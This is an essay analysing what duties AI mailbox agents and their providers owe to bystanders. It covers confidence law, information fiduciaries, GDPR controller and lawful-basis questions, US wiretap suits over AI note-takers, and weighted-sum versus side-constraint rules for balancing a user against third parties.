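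But Daniel confided in Maya, not in her provider. Later English cases deal with recipients nobody confided in. In the *Spycatcher* case of 1988, Lord Goff explained that a duty of confidence can arise when information reaches someone who has notice that it is confidential. His examples included a private diary dropped in a public place and an obviously confidential document blown out of a window by an electric fan. In 2004 the House of Lords held a newspaper liable for publishing details of the model Naomi Campbell's treatment for addiction. In such privacy cases, courts now ask whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy and no longer require a prior relationship of confidence. English law would clearly cover the misaddressed doctor's letter and may therefore stop a recipient from using it, while the American ethics rule only requires a lawyer to report its arrival.

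Much therefore depends on notice. Because the test is objective, a court could ask what a reasonable person would have realised from the same message, and hold Maya, the deployer or the provider to that standard, without having to find out what the software "knew". No settled line of cases applies the test to agents, but a careful reader would look for several signs. The clearest is a request to keep something private. The subject matter and the number of recipients also count. The standard footer declaring every email from a company confidential is much weaker evidence, because it appears whatever the email contains.

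Agents can easily miss these signs, because many search a correspondence and load only the matching passages instead of reading all of it. If Daniel wrote "between us" in one message and mentioned the medication in the next, the search may return only the medication. A person who had read both messages would have notice of his request, and it would be odd if a company could escape the duty by building software that reads in fragments. A designer can avoid the problem by storing any request for confidence with the text it covers, so that a search returns both.

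It is harder to show that the provider had notice. The provider knows that mailboxes in general contain confidences, but probably not that this sentence in this mailbox is one. Holding the text to serve Maya looks defensible, since Daniel must expect her to use some mail software. If the provider trained a model on the message, or its staff read it for their own purposes, it would find it much harder to argue that it had no reason to suspect a confidence.

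People whom others mention face a further difficulty. The In-House Lawyer's *Whose confidential information is it anyway?* describes a judgment that adds a fourth requirement from *Fraser v Evans* to Megarry's list, which is that the claimant must be the person to whom the confidence is owed. If Tom told Priya about his marriage in confidence, he may be able to enforce that confidence even after Priya tells Maya. But if Priya only noticed that he had moved out, no one confided anything, and Tom would have to rely on the newer privacy cases.

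Megarry also raised a problem that software handles better than people do. Someone who learns something in confidence may use what is public but must take no advantage of what is private, and it is hard to see how anyone could separate the two in his own head. Megarry considered whether the recipient could commission someone else to find the solution afresh without telling him the secret, and thought this "artificial in the extreme". An agent can do the equivalent routinely. If Maya's agent has read something it should not use, it can start a new session without the message and plan the lunch again, provided its memory does not carry the fact across.

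### Information fiduciaries

A company that runs agents on its own servers handles far more confidences than any single lawyer. Jack Balkin, who co-wrote the earlier proposal on liability for software without intentions, has argued for years that the law should treat such data companies as "information fiduciaries". *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* argues that people depend on digital companies that know a great deal about them, can't see what those companies do, and so have to trust them, much as they trust doctors. The companies should therefore owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Care and confidentiality would "run with the data", so a company could pass data only to others who accept the same duties. Loyalty would forbid a company to profit by betraying or manipulating its users. Balkin doesn't think Facebook is like a doctor in every respect, and he would scale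 the duties to the business.

Balkin's essays differ on whether these duties would reach Daniel. *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016) says that fiduciary duties are owed to "end-users, clients and customers". It gives the general public a separate protection against what Balkin calls algorithmic nuisance, in which a business uses its computing power to push the harms of its activities onto others, as a factory does with smoke. *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* acknowledges that users disclose information about their friends and relatives as well as themselves. Its main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz taken by some 300,000 people exposed the data of an estimated 87 million of their Facebook friends. Those friends were all Facebook users, so the case doesn't show what Facebook would owe someone who doesn't use it. *The Fiduciary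 Model of Privacy* (2020) proposes that companies have duties towards users and also "toward any persons whose data they collect".

That last wording covers Daniel, but the original argument doesn't. Balkin justifies the duties by the trust that users place in a company, and he relies on the same relationship to answer the objection that American free speech law protects companies that disclose what they know. Daniel has placed no trust in Maya's provider. In the 2020 essay, Balkin extends the duty to people like Daniel by making it a condition of the legal immunity that online platforms have for what others post. A provider whose agent composes its own emails may not have that immunity, in which case the condition would not bind it.

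A provider also shouldn't owe Daniel a duty of loyalty. It can keep his data safe and confidential while it serves Maya, but it can't be loyal to both of them when she is negotiating with him.

The best-known critics are Lina Khan and David Pozen, who set out their case in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* and summarise it in an online *Symposium*. They argue that directors of a company like Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. Doctors need sensitive information to treat a patient, they say, whereas Facebook doesn't need it to connect people but demands it as a condition of use. They add that a fiduciary's client should understand the terms of the relationship, and most users don't. They also fear that treating such companies as fiduciaries distracts lawmakers from what they see as the real source of harm, which is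 market dominance and a business model built on surveillance.

Andrew Tuch replies in the LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that the duty would fall on the company, not its directors, so the directors would not have divided loyalties. Balkin also sees no conflict with duties to shareholders. That seems legally correct, though a company that depends on advertising would have a strong reason to interpret its duty narrowly.

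Some of these objections are weaker for AI agents. An agent has to read mail to answer it, and it exercises something closer to professional skill than a social network does. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions also has less reason to exploit what its agents read. But the users' confusion remains. EPIC, an American privacy group, warns in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest that does not exist.

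Khan and Pozen's summary, like much of Balkin's work, is about users. But their remedy might do more for bystanders than his, because a limit on what a company may collect or sell protects everyone the data describes, without requiring them to show a relationship with the company.

### How far a role excuses ignoring outsiders

Under the comment to Rule 4.4, a lawyer may put the client's interests ahead of other people's. Most of us would think badly of a private person who did that as thoroughly as some lawyers do. Philosophers use the term role morality for the idea that a role can permit, or even require, what would otherwise be wrong. If that idea applies to agents, a provider could say that Maya's agent works for Maya and that Daniel's troubles are someone else's responsibility.

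One defence, from Charles Fried's *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), is that we may favour our friends over strangers who need help more, and that a lawyer is a friend of a limited, legal kind. This supports giving Maya's lunch more attention than Daniel's, but it doesn't obviously support harming Daniel, since friendship doesn't excuse harming strangers either.

The more common defence is that a lawyer can concentrate on one side because the other side has a lawyer too and a judge decides between them. David Luban named this the "adversary system excuse" and examined it in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). He argued that the lawyer's role justifies an act only if the adversary system justifies the role, so the excuse can be no stronger than the case for that system. He found the case strong for criminal defence, where one person faces the power of the state. In ordinary civil disputes, he thought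 the system was merely no worse than the alternatives, which is too little to excuse serious harm to others.

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum objected to a different defense, in which professionals justify what they do by redescribing it. A lawyer who misleads a jury may call it advocacy, but the jurors have still been misled. Applbaum discussed Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king and then, with the same professional detachment, the Revolution that beheaded the king. Applbaum argued that a profession can define its own roles, but defining a role that includes wronging people doesn't by itself make wronging them morally permissible, and any justification has to address the people affected.

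Both arguments count against an agent that ignores bystanders. There is no judge in Maya's mailbox, and nobody speaks for Daniel, who doesn't know that anything is going on. Lawyers accept that this matters. When a lawyer asks a court for an order in the other side's absence, Model Rule 3.3(d) requires the lawyer to disclose all material facts, including those that hurt the client. A landlord negotiating with Maya's agent can look after himself, so the agent has more licence to take her side in that case.

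Duties to bystanders can make clients trust an agent less. Clients speak freely to lawyers because lawyers are partisan, and Maya may stop using an agent that seems to be watching her on Daniel's behalf. But restraint requires much less of an agent than advocacy does. An agent that leaves the medication out of an email isn't siding with Daniel against Maya, who still gets the table for eight she wanted. Maya also doesn't need a special excuse to favour herself in small ways, as everyone does. The agent's role matters only when someone uses it to defend an act that would be wrong if Maya did it herself, and in a private mailbox the role provides no justification beyond those Maya already has.

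### Which duties carry over to an agent

Duties to refrain from something carry over best. An agent can refuse to gather material whose only use is to humiliate someone, stop reading misdirected mail and report it, and respect a confidence when a message includes a confidentiality notice. None of this requires the agent to have a conscience or a professional career, and a deployer can test all of it before release by planting suitable messages in a trial mailbox.

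The mechanisms that make professionals comply don't carry over to AI agents. A client can't release a lawyer from Rule 4.4, and a lawyer who breaks it risks professional discipline. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that American law imposes such non-waivable duties only in certain fields. California, for instance, licenses talent agencies and forbids them to split fees with employers. Managing someone's email is not one of those fields, so a provider can narrow its duties in its terms of service, even towards its own users. Daniel's protection then lasts only as long as the provider's policy, unless a statute or regulator backs it.

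Some duties also depend on professional judgment. The employer's lawyer in Opinion 11-460 has to work out whether any law requires notice, explain the risks to the client and take responsibility for the advice. Under the comment to Rule 4.4, even the decision to return a stray document unread is ordinarily the lawyer's when no law requires it. An agent can gather the information for these decisions, but it should leave them to a person. In a law firm that person is easy to find, because lawyers keep their own duties when they delegate the reading to software. At home that person is Maya, who has no training in making such decisions and may not want to hear about them.

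## Checking what data and communications law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives Daniel rights because the data are about him, even if he has never dealt with Maya's provider or confided in it. The United Kingdom's version, the UK GDPR, is still very similar. How much these rights help Daniel depends on a few questions that a deployer has to answer in order. The answers for Maya at home differ a lot from those for her employer.

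### Does the GDPR apply?

The GDPR covers almost anything a computer does with personal data, including reading and storing it. But Article 2 exempts a person acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". This household exemption is why you don't need a legal justification for your address book. Recital 18, an explanatory note that precedes the articles, gives correspondence and holding addresses as examples, and excludes anything connected with a professional or commercial activity from the exemption.

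The EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish parish worker put up web pages about her colleagues, mentioning that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. The Court held that the exemption did not cover pages that an indefinite number of people could read. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner whose windows had been broken installed a camera that also recorded the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. He only wanted to protect his family, but the Court held that filming a public space was not a purely household activity.

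Maya is probably exempt if she uses her own subscription and private mailbox to plan a lunch with colleagues she likes. She would lose the exemption if the agent posted the guest list and everyone's diets on a public page, and probably if she organised the lunch as a manager from her work account. It is less clear whether she is still exempt when the agent looks up the departing colleague online. Looking up a friend seems as personal as writing to one, but an agent that compiles everything it can find reaches outside the home, rather like the camera in *Ryneš*.

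The exemption does not cover the companies that provide Maya's agent. Recital 18 states that the GDPR applies to controllers or processors "which provide the means" for personal or household processing. So when Maya is exempt, Daniel has no data protection claim against her, but he may have one against her provider.

That claim can also fail because of geography. Suppose Maya lives in Ohio and Daniel lives in Paris. A provider with no establishment in the EU comes under the GDPR only if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. The provider offers Daniel nothing, so he may have no claim even though he is in France.

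### Who is the controller?

A controller decides why and how to process personal data. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* describes controllers as "the main decision makers". Two organisations can be joint controllers. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties, mainly to follow instructions and keep the data secure. Only a controller owes Daniel notice, a copy of his data or a decision about deleting it.

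Regulators agree that the agent is never the controller. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, the Spanish authority (AEPD)'s February 2026 guidance treats an agent as a technical means and holds responsible whoever deploys it and determines the purposes and essential means of the processing. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, also rejects treating agents as legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said in October that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) applies the same principle to advertising. Maya's employer therefore can't defend itself by arguing that nobody told the agent to open Daniel's message.

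At work, the employer is normally the controller and the provider is its processor. If the provider also uses the mail for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use. The Irish regulator's statement deals specifically with training. The employer may then share some of the responsibility. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a German clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court of Justice held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

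Home use leaves a gap. If Maya is exempt and the provider merely follows her instructions, the provider looks like a processor without a controller. It has to keep Daniel's message secure, but nobody has to tell him about it or give him a copy. Treating the provider as a controller could close this gap. Maya chooses the task, but the provider chooses the model, the servers, what the agent stores and for how long, and she can't negotiate any of it. The Spanish reference to "essential means" supports this view. The ICO also doubts that members of the public have the skills to govern an agent without help, and it stresses the responsibility of suppliers. But that is not a ruling on who the controller is when the user is a private person.

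People probably often use private agents for work. If Maya connects hers to her work mailbox without asking her employer, she can hardly call this a household activity, and her employer may not know that colleagues' messages now go to another company. The ICO warns that staff who experiment with agents may soon process personal data in ways their organisation did not anticipate.

### What lawful basis covers Daniel?

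If the employer has deployed the agent and is the controller, it needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Daniel hasn't consented, and Maya can't consent for him. The contract basis covers only processing that is necessary for a contract with the person the data describe, and a farewell lunch isn't necessary for Daniel's employment contract. That leaves legitimate interests, which permits processing that is necessary for the interests of the controller or someone else, unless the person's interests or rights override them. The Court of Justice divides this test into three steps.

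The first is purpose, meaning that the interest must be lawful, real and reasonably specific. This is usually easy to show. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court accepted that even a purely commercial interest can qualify. Arranging a lunch qualifies, but "helping staff work better" is much vaguer, and the ICO warns organisations against setting purposes so broadly that they cover everything an agent might do.

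Mailbox agents are most likely to fail at the next step, necessity. The employer has to ask whether it could reasonably achieve the same purpose with less intrusion. An agent planning a lunch for eight needs some dates and food preferences. It could search those eight people's recent messages for a few relevant terms, or ask them directly. Reading ten years of mail isn't necessary, even if it might lead to a slightly better choice of restaurant. Some of the companies and experts the ICO consulted wanted users to choose in advance what an agent can open for each purpose, while others argued that agents work better with wide access. The ICO itself thinks organisations should not grant access "just because it might be useful in the future".

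The last step is to weigh the employer's interest against Daniel's, taking into account what he could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, the likely consequences and any safeguards. A colleague who once wrote that he hates fish would expect someone to remember it when ordering lunch, but not that his employer would end up with a list of who drinks and who doesn't. The employer has a better case if the agent deletes its notes after the booking.

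An employer can't do this assessment for every message, so it will assess a type of task, such as planning events. It has to consider Daniel's particular circumstances only if he objects under Article 21, and he can't object unless he knows about the agent. British law now lets controllers skip the balancing step for a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, but arranging a lunch is not one of them.

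### Special category data

A legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing the sentence about medication. Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, which include data about health, religion and sex life, unless one of ten conditions also applies. Daniel hasn't given explicit consent or manifestly made the information public himself, either of which would meet a condition. The other conditions cover matters such as medical care, legal claims and obligations under employment law, and none obviously applies to a lunch.

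In *Lindqvist* the Court treated the injured foot as health data, so it would be hard to argue that a passing remark is too trivial to count. Later judgments go further. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court held that publishing the name of an official's spouse or partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation and so came under the prohibition. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, even one sensitive item brings the whole batch under the prohibition.

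Almost any mailbox is a batch of this kind. Read literally, the Meta judgment could stop an employer from letting an agent search staff mail at all, and would raise awkward questions about ordinary mail servers. A 2019 case about Google's search engine offers a more practical reading. The Court held that the prohibition applied to Google only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant after someone had asked it to remove a link. An employer could similarly argue that it can't control what people write in emails and should only have to act once it finds something sensitive. That argument is weaker for an agent than for a search engine, because the agent's model can usually recognise a remark about medication as soon as it reads one.

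The ICO asks organisations to assess whether an agent might infer and use special category data even when its task doesn't call for any. If it might, they need an Article 9 condition and must make people aware of the possibility, or they could restrict the agent's ability to do so. The ICO expects explicit consent to be difficult unless people have a genuine choice, such as when a user chooses a more personalised service. Daniel doesn't use the service, so he has no such choice, and the technical restriction is the realistic option for him. In Maya's case, the agent could write "one guest needs non-alcoholic drinks" in its notes and leave out the reason. That reduces the problem but doesn't entirely solve it, because the agent has still read the message.

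### Notice to people who never met the controller

Article 14 applies when a controller gets personal data from someone other than the person they describe. The controller must tell that person who it is, what it is doing and on what lawful basis, what kinds of data it holds, where they came from, who receives them and what rights the person has. It has a month at most. If it writes to the person or passes the data on before then, it must give notice by that point. (Daniel wrote to a member of the company's staff, so a lawyer might argue that the company collected the data from him directly. In that case Article 13 would require notice at the time of collection.)

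The ICO's report helps bystanders most where it confirms that the duty to be transparent applies even to organisations that have no direct relationship with the people concerned. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people can't use their rights because they don't know that an organisation is handling their data.

A controller is exempt from notifying people individually if this is impossible or would involve disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, including by making the information public. Under European regulators' guidelines, for example, a large hospital that asks every patient for the names of two relatives needn't write to all those relatives. In 2019, however, the Polish authority fined the company Bisnode about €220,000. Bisnode had gathered data on millions of traders from public registers, emailed those whose email addresses it had and posted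 a notice on its website for the rest. The authority thought this was not enough, since the company had postal addresses or telephone numbers for many of the others.

By that standard, an employer has no excuse for leaving Daniel uninformed, because it can describe the agent in its staff privacy notice. It could inform outside correspondents with a line and a link in its email signatures. Tom is much harder to inform. The company may have no address for him, and a full notice would have to disclose that the company got the news about his marriage from Priya. The exception seems right in his case, but it leaves him with only a general notice on the website of a company he may never have heard of.

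### Access and erasure

Under Article 15, Daniel can ask his employer for a copy of the data it holds about him, which can include what the agent has stored. The employer normally has a month to respond. Inside Privacy reports that the Spanish guidance extends the rights of access, correction and erasure to agents' memories and logs. It also warns that detailed logs, though useful to auditors, can hold too much personal data.

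A request from Tom would be more complicated. The company has to protect other people's rights when it answers, so it might remove Priya's name, though Tom could probably guess who wrote the note. The company would also have to find the note. The ICO worries that complex data flows will make it harder to identify the information held "for an individual user". It must be harder still when the person has no account and appears in the agent's memory as "Priya's friend".

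Article 17 entitles Daniel to have his data erased when the company no longer needs it or when he successfully objects. But deleting the agent's note about his medication doesn't delete his message, which Maya may have good reasons to keep. The next time she plans a lunch, the agent could find the message and write the same note. The company could prevent this by storing an instruction not to record his medication, but that instruction would also be data about Daniel. A general rule against storing anyone's health details would avoid the problem.

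### What the regulators have left open

None of these answers is specific to agents, and regulators are still working out how to apply them. The ICO ran a call for evidence from 8 October to 20 November 2026. The responses will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO made 30 separate requests (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). It asked, for example, how developers can help deployers set out who is controller and who is processor, and how companies assess legitimate interests when they train the models that coordinate other agents. Deployers will have to wait for guidance on how to weigh a correspondent's interests against a user's convenience.

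The ICO comes close to addressing this problem when it asks for summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did "and with whose data". Such a record would mention Daniel, but it wouldn't help him much if only Maya saw it.

The Spanish guidance, as Inside Privacy describes it, is mainly for organisations, so it doesn't settle what a provider owes when the user is exempt. Its worked example is an agent that books a business trip when one appears in an employee's calendar. The employee is the only person whose data matter much in that example.

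Britain's competition, finance, data protection and communications regulators work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how they will cooperate as more people use them. On 16 November they sent ministers a letter that, according to the DRCF (2026), sets out what they expect of firms that bring such agents to market. The regulators' own summaries of the two documents do not distinguish people who use personal agents from people whose data is in those users' mailboxes, and they do not resolve who the data controller is when someone uses a personal agent.

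### One party's consent or everyone's

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Bystanders who sue over AI there often rely on wiretap statutes, which lawmakers originally wrote with telephones in mind.

Under the federal Wiretap Act, one party to a conversation can consent to someone else listening in, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort. So if Maya agrees, her agent can follow her call with Daniel. California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires all parties to consent. Section 631 covers reading or learning the contents of a message in transit, and section 632 covers recording a confidential conversation. A victim can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, which is why so many of these suits are in California.

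These laws give Daniel's old message little protection. In *Konop v Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), a federal appeals court held that interception means acquiring a message while it is being transmitted, not opening it in storage, and section 631 has a similar limit. A separate federal statute prohibits accessing stored mail without authorisation, but Maya can authorise others to read messages sent to her. So an agent that searches last year's mail with her permission has a fairly low risk of breaking these laws.

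An agent that scans each message as it arrives runs a greater risk of violating wiretap law. In 2013, people without Gmail accounts sued Google for scanning the messages they sent to Gmail users. Google argued that anyone who emails a Gmail user accepts the scanning. Judge Lucy Koh disagreed and let the wiretap claims proceed. The following year, she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, partly because some of them might have known about the scanning and so consented to it. Without a class, such a case is much less attractive to a lawyer, since few people would sue on their own over a scanned email.

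The European ePrivacy Directive also covers communications in transit. It prohibits anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping or storing them without the consent of "the users concerned". The phrase most naturally means that everyone in the conversation has to agree, which would put European law closer to California law than to US federal law.

### A tape recorder or an eavesdropper?

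Even in California, a person doesn't violate section 631 by listening to her own conversation. The software on Maya's call needs Daniel's consent as well as hers if it counts as a third party, but not if it is only her tool, because then nobody else is listening.

In the leading case, *Ribas v Clark* (1985), a woman asked a lawyer to listen on a phone extension while she spoke to her husband. California's Supreme Court held that the husband could sue the lawyer. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterwards from sharing it live with an unannounced listener, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". By that reasoning, Daniel takes the risk that Maya will later tell somebody what he said, but not the risk that somebody else is secretly listening as he speaks.

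Federal judges in California have since disagreed about whether a software company that records visits to a client's website is a third party. In *Graham v Noom* (2021), the judge compared the company to a tape recorder because it only held the data for the client. In *Javier v Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge held that a company was a third party if it was capable of using the data for its own purposes, even if it had never done so.

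In *Ambriz v Google*, a court applied the second approach to an AI product. The plaintiffs had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu, which used a Google product that transcribed calls live and suggested answers to staff. They said nobody had told them Google was listening. Google pointed out that its terms barred it from training models on the calls without those companies' permission. In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was able to use the data, whatever it had promised. She ruled only on the allegations and didn't find that Google had broken the law.

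The capability test is demanding because almost any provider that runs a model on its own servers could technically use what passes through it, even if its contract promises not to. A provider would be safer if the model ran on Maya's laptop or if the system kept the text unreadable to its staff and training systems. Daniel can't see the contract between Maya and her provider, let alone enforce it, so a test that relied on the contract would leave him to trust a company he didn't choose. One objection to the capability test is that it treats a careful provider just like a careless one.

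*Brewer v Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, is closer to Maya's situation. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, joined a video call on which another participant used Otter's note-taking software. He alleges that Otter recorded him without his consent and used the recording to train its models. The court later combined his suit with similar ones. If Otter did train on the calls, it would probably count as a third party under either approach, because it used the conversation for its own purposes. Its defence would then depend largely on consent, which the person who invited the software can't give on Brewer's behalf.

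These disputes were still spreading in October 2026, when Bleicher and Landis wrote in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that plaintiffs continued to sue over voice agents, note-takers and built-in assistants. Lawyers' advice to companies still draws heavily on allegations. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* relies on the claims against Otter and on a newer complaint that Granola's note-taker joined video calls without the participants' knowledge.

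Plaintiffs can also lose when they can't show what the software read. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a suit alleging that Google's Gemini assistant tracked the plaintiffs' email, chats and video calls. The plaintiffs had given too few details about the data Google accessed, though the judge allowed them to try again. They were users, who can at least look at their own accounts and settings, while a bystander like Daniel can't look at Maya's.

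Until higher courts settle the question, a cautious deployer would have the agent announce itself on every live call and leave if anyone objects. This takes a few seconds and satisfies both the federal and the California rule.

### What the law asks of each party

Under the GDPR, Daniel can complain to a regulator for free, and he can claim compensation from a controller or processor whose breach has harmed him, including for distress. The table shows which duties he could hold each party to and where he has nothing to rely on. The EU's AI Act adds some duties for providers and deployers, but personal data isn't its main subject.

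| Party | European and British data protection law | American interception law | Where a bystander has no remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at home | No duties while the use is purely personal; a controller's duties if she publishes the data or uses the agent for work | Her own consent is enough under federal law; California requires everyone's on a live call | Daniel can't use these laws to stop her agent from reading and remembering his old message |
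| Deployer | A lawful basis, an Article 9 condition for sensitive data, notice, and answers to requests for access, erasure or objection | The same consent rules; in California it may also be liable for helping a vendor to listen in | Tom has rights against the company but may never learn that he needs them |
| Provider | As a processor: security and obedience to instructions. As a controller: everything that a deployer owes | In California, it may count as a third party if it is able to use the conversation for itself | If it is only a processor for an exempt user, nobody owes Daniel notice or a copy; if it has no link to Europe, the GDPR may not apply at all |

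## Deciding how much weight bystanders get against the user

The law lets Maya's agent do much that Daniel would object to, especially when she uses it at home. Whoever trains or configures the agent has to decide which of those things it will do. This is a problem of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the right goals. Much of the early work considered a single person whose goals the system should serve. A mailbox agent also affects Daniel, the other guests and the restaurant, so its developer has to choose whose interests to include in its objective, which is whatever the developer trains or instructs it to pursue. The developer must also choose how the agent should treat those interests. It could weigh Daniel's interest in keeping his medication private against Maya's convenience, or treat his privacy as a limit that it won't cross for her.

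### Three possible rules

The simplest rule is to serve the user within the law. Maya then knows whom the agent works for, and legislatures and courts decide what Daniel is entitled to, which they have more authority to do than a software company. The agent also has to use less of its own judgment, which will sometimes be wrong about the feelings of people it has never met. The rule works worst where the law has gaps. If Maya lives in Ohio and wants all the guests to know why Daniel doesn't drink, the agent writes the email. It would do the same for any spiteful user, without the embarrassment that might make a human assistant hesitate.

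Another rule is to maximise the user's benefit plus a weight, *w*, times everyone else's. If *w* is 0, only Maya counts, and if it is 1, everyone counts equally. Such an agent responds to how much is at stake, so it would break a small confidence to prevent a serious injury. The economist John Harsanyi gave this approach a formal basis in 1955. He showed that if individuals and the group satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the group must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem doesn't determine the weights.

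Using a weighted sum can lead to bad results for either Maya or Daniel. With *w* at 1, an agent applying for a flat on Maya's behalf would let a needier applicant have it, and Maya could fairly complain that the agent wasn't working for her. Daniel can lose too, because "everyone else" includes people who would enjoy hearing about him. Suppose six curious guests would each gain 1 unit from learning about the medication, Daniel would lose 5, and Maya doesn't care. Daniel and the guests together gain 1 unit, so an agent maximising the sum would tell the guests for any *w* above 0.

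The last rule is to serve the user subject to side constraints. A side constraint limits what anyone may do to a person, whatever others would gain. Robert Nozick, who made the term familiar in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought such limits reflect the fact that people are separate and not resources for one another. If the agent may not pass on a confidence to people who don't need it, the guests' curiosity can't justify sharing it. The agent can still take Maya's side over the flat, as a lawyer would.

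Following a constraint can be the wrong choice in an emergency. If Daniel collapses at the lunch and a paramedic asks what medication he takes, an agent that strictly follows its constraint won't answer. Nozick himself left open whether constraints may be broken to prevent a catastrophe. Constraints are also hard to apply to risks. Almost any email could reach the wrong person, so an agent forbidden to create any risk of a leak can send almost none.

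### A worked example

Suppose Maya hires a caterer and asks the agent to send over the thread in which her guests discussed food and some mentioned illnesses. Using invented numbers, say that forwarding the whole thread is worth 1 unit to Maya, but there is a 1 in 200 chance that it harms a bystander by 300 units, perhaps because the caterer knows that person's manager. The expected harm is 300 ÷ 200, or 1.5 units.

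The agent could instead first redact whatever the caterer doesn't need from the thread. Maya's benefit is then 0.9, because she may have to answer a follow-up question. The chance of harm falls to 1 in 2,000, so the expected loss is 0.15. Each option's score is Maya's benefit minus *w* times the expected loss.

| Option | Benefit to Maya | Expected loss to bystanders | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 0.1 | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 10 |
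|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the whole thread | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.85 | −0.5 | −14 |
| Redact, then forward | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.885 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| Send nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Redaction beats forwarding when 0.9 − 0.15*w* is greater than 1 − 1.5*w*, or when *w* is above 0.1 ÷ 1.35, which is about 0.074. So the agent should redact even if it is far from impartial and counts a loss to Daniel at only a thirteenth of the same loss to Maya. But more weight for bystanders isn't always better, because if *w* is above 6, the agent sends nothing and Maya has no lunch.

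The threshold depends heavily on the loss figure of 300. For any loss *L*, redaction is the better choice when *w* times *L* is greater than about 22. If the agent estimated the loss at 30, it would redact only if *w* were at least 0.74. A developer could choose a generous weight and still get a careless agent if the model underestimates the harm a leak would do. Testing those estimates probably matters more than choosing the exact weight.

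Under the first rule, the agent forwards the whole thread wherever that is lawful. Under the third, the result depends on how the developer words the constraint. "Never cause a leak" rules out both ways of sending the thread. "Leave out health details that the recipient doesn't need" leads to redaction without any estimates, which is a good reason to write constraints on the agent's actions rather than on their consequences.

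### Judging the choice as a policy

If Maya forwarded one such thread herself, the chance of harming someone would be 1 in 200, and most of her friends would forgive her if it happened. But copies of the same model make the same choice for many users. Over a million runs, forwarding the whole thread harms about 5,000 people, while redacting it harms about 500. Redacting therefore spares 4,500 people, and users lose 100,000 units of convenience in total, or about 22 units for each person spared.

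Multiplying everything by a million doesn't change which option scores higher, but it keeps people from rounding a small chance down to zero, as they often do with single decisions. Anthropic recommends a similar exercise to Claude, imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic uses the exercise mainly to think about what the senders might intend, but it works just as well for the people in the data. The agent can imagine 1,000 threads like this one and ask how many contain something that would hurt somebody.

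Risks also add up for each person. If Daniel appears in 200 such threads, the chance that at least one of them harms him is about 63% when agents forward everything and about 10% when they redact. No single user's agent can see this combined risk, but a provider can account for it when training the model.

A policy can have the agent forward a thread about parking unchanged and redact one about allergies. Anthropic would object to refusing both, since it warns Claude against refusing reasonable requests because of "possible but highly unlikely harms". It also doesn't want Claude to deliver a watered-down version of a task without telling the user. So the agent should redact the allergy thread and tell Maya it did so, and she can then decide whether the caterer needs more.

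### Where adding up fails

Suppose redaction saves one person from a loss of 300 and costs each user 0.1. If *w* is 1, the inconvenience of 3,001 users outweighs that person's loss. Many people think this result is wrong. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a case in which Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and the station can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue Jones at once, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint remotely as serious as his.

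One can reply that we constantly impose small risks of grave harm on each other, for instance by driving to lunch. On this view, a policy is acceptable if each person could accept it before knowing who will be unlucky. That test also favours redaction. A person loses 0.1 each time she is the user and gains 1.35 each time she is the bystander, so she does better under redaction unless she uses an agent more than about 13 times for every time she appears in someone else's thread. If everyone used agents about equally, people would appear in roughly as many threads as they sent, so most would stay well below that ratio. Daniel has no agent, so he faces only the risks, and a policy that relied on everyone sharing in the benefits would be hard to justify to him.

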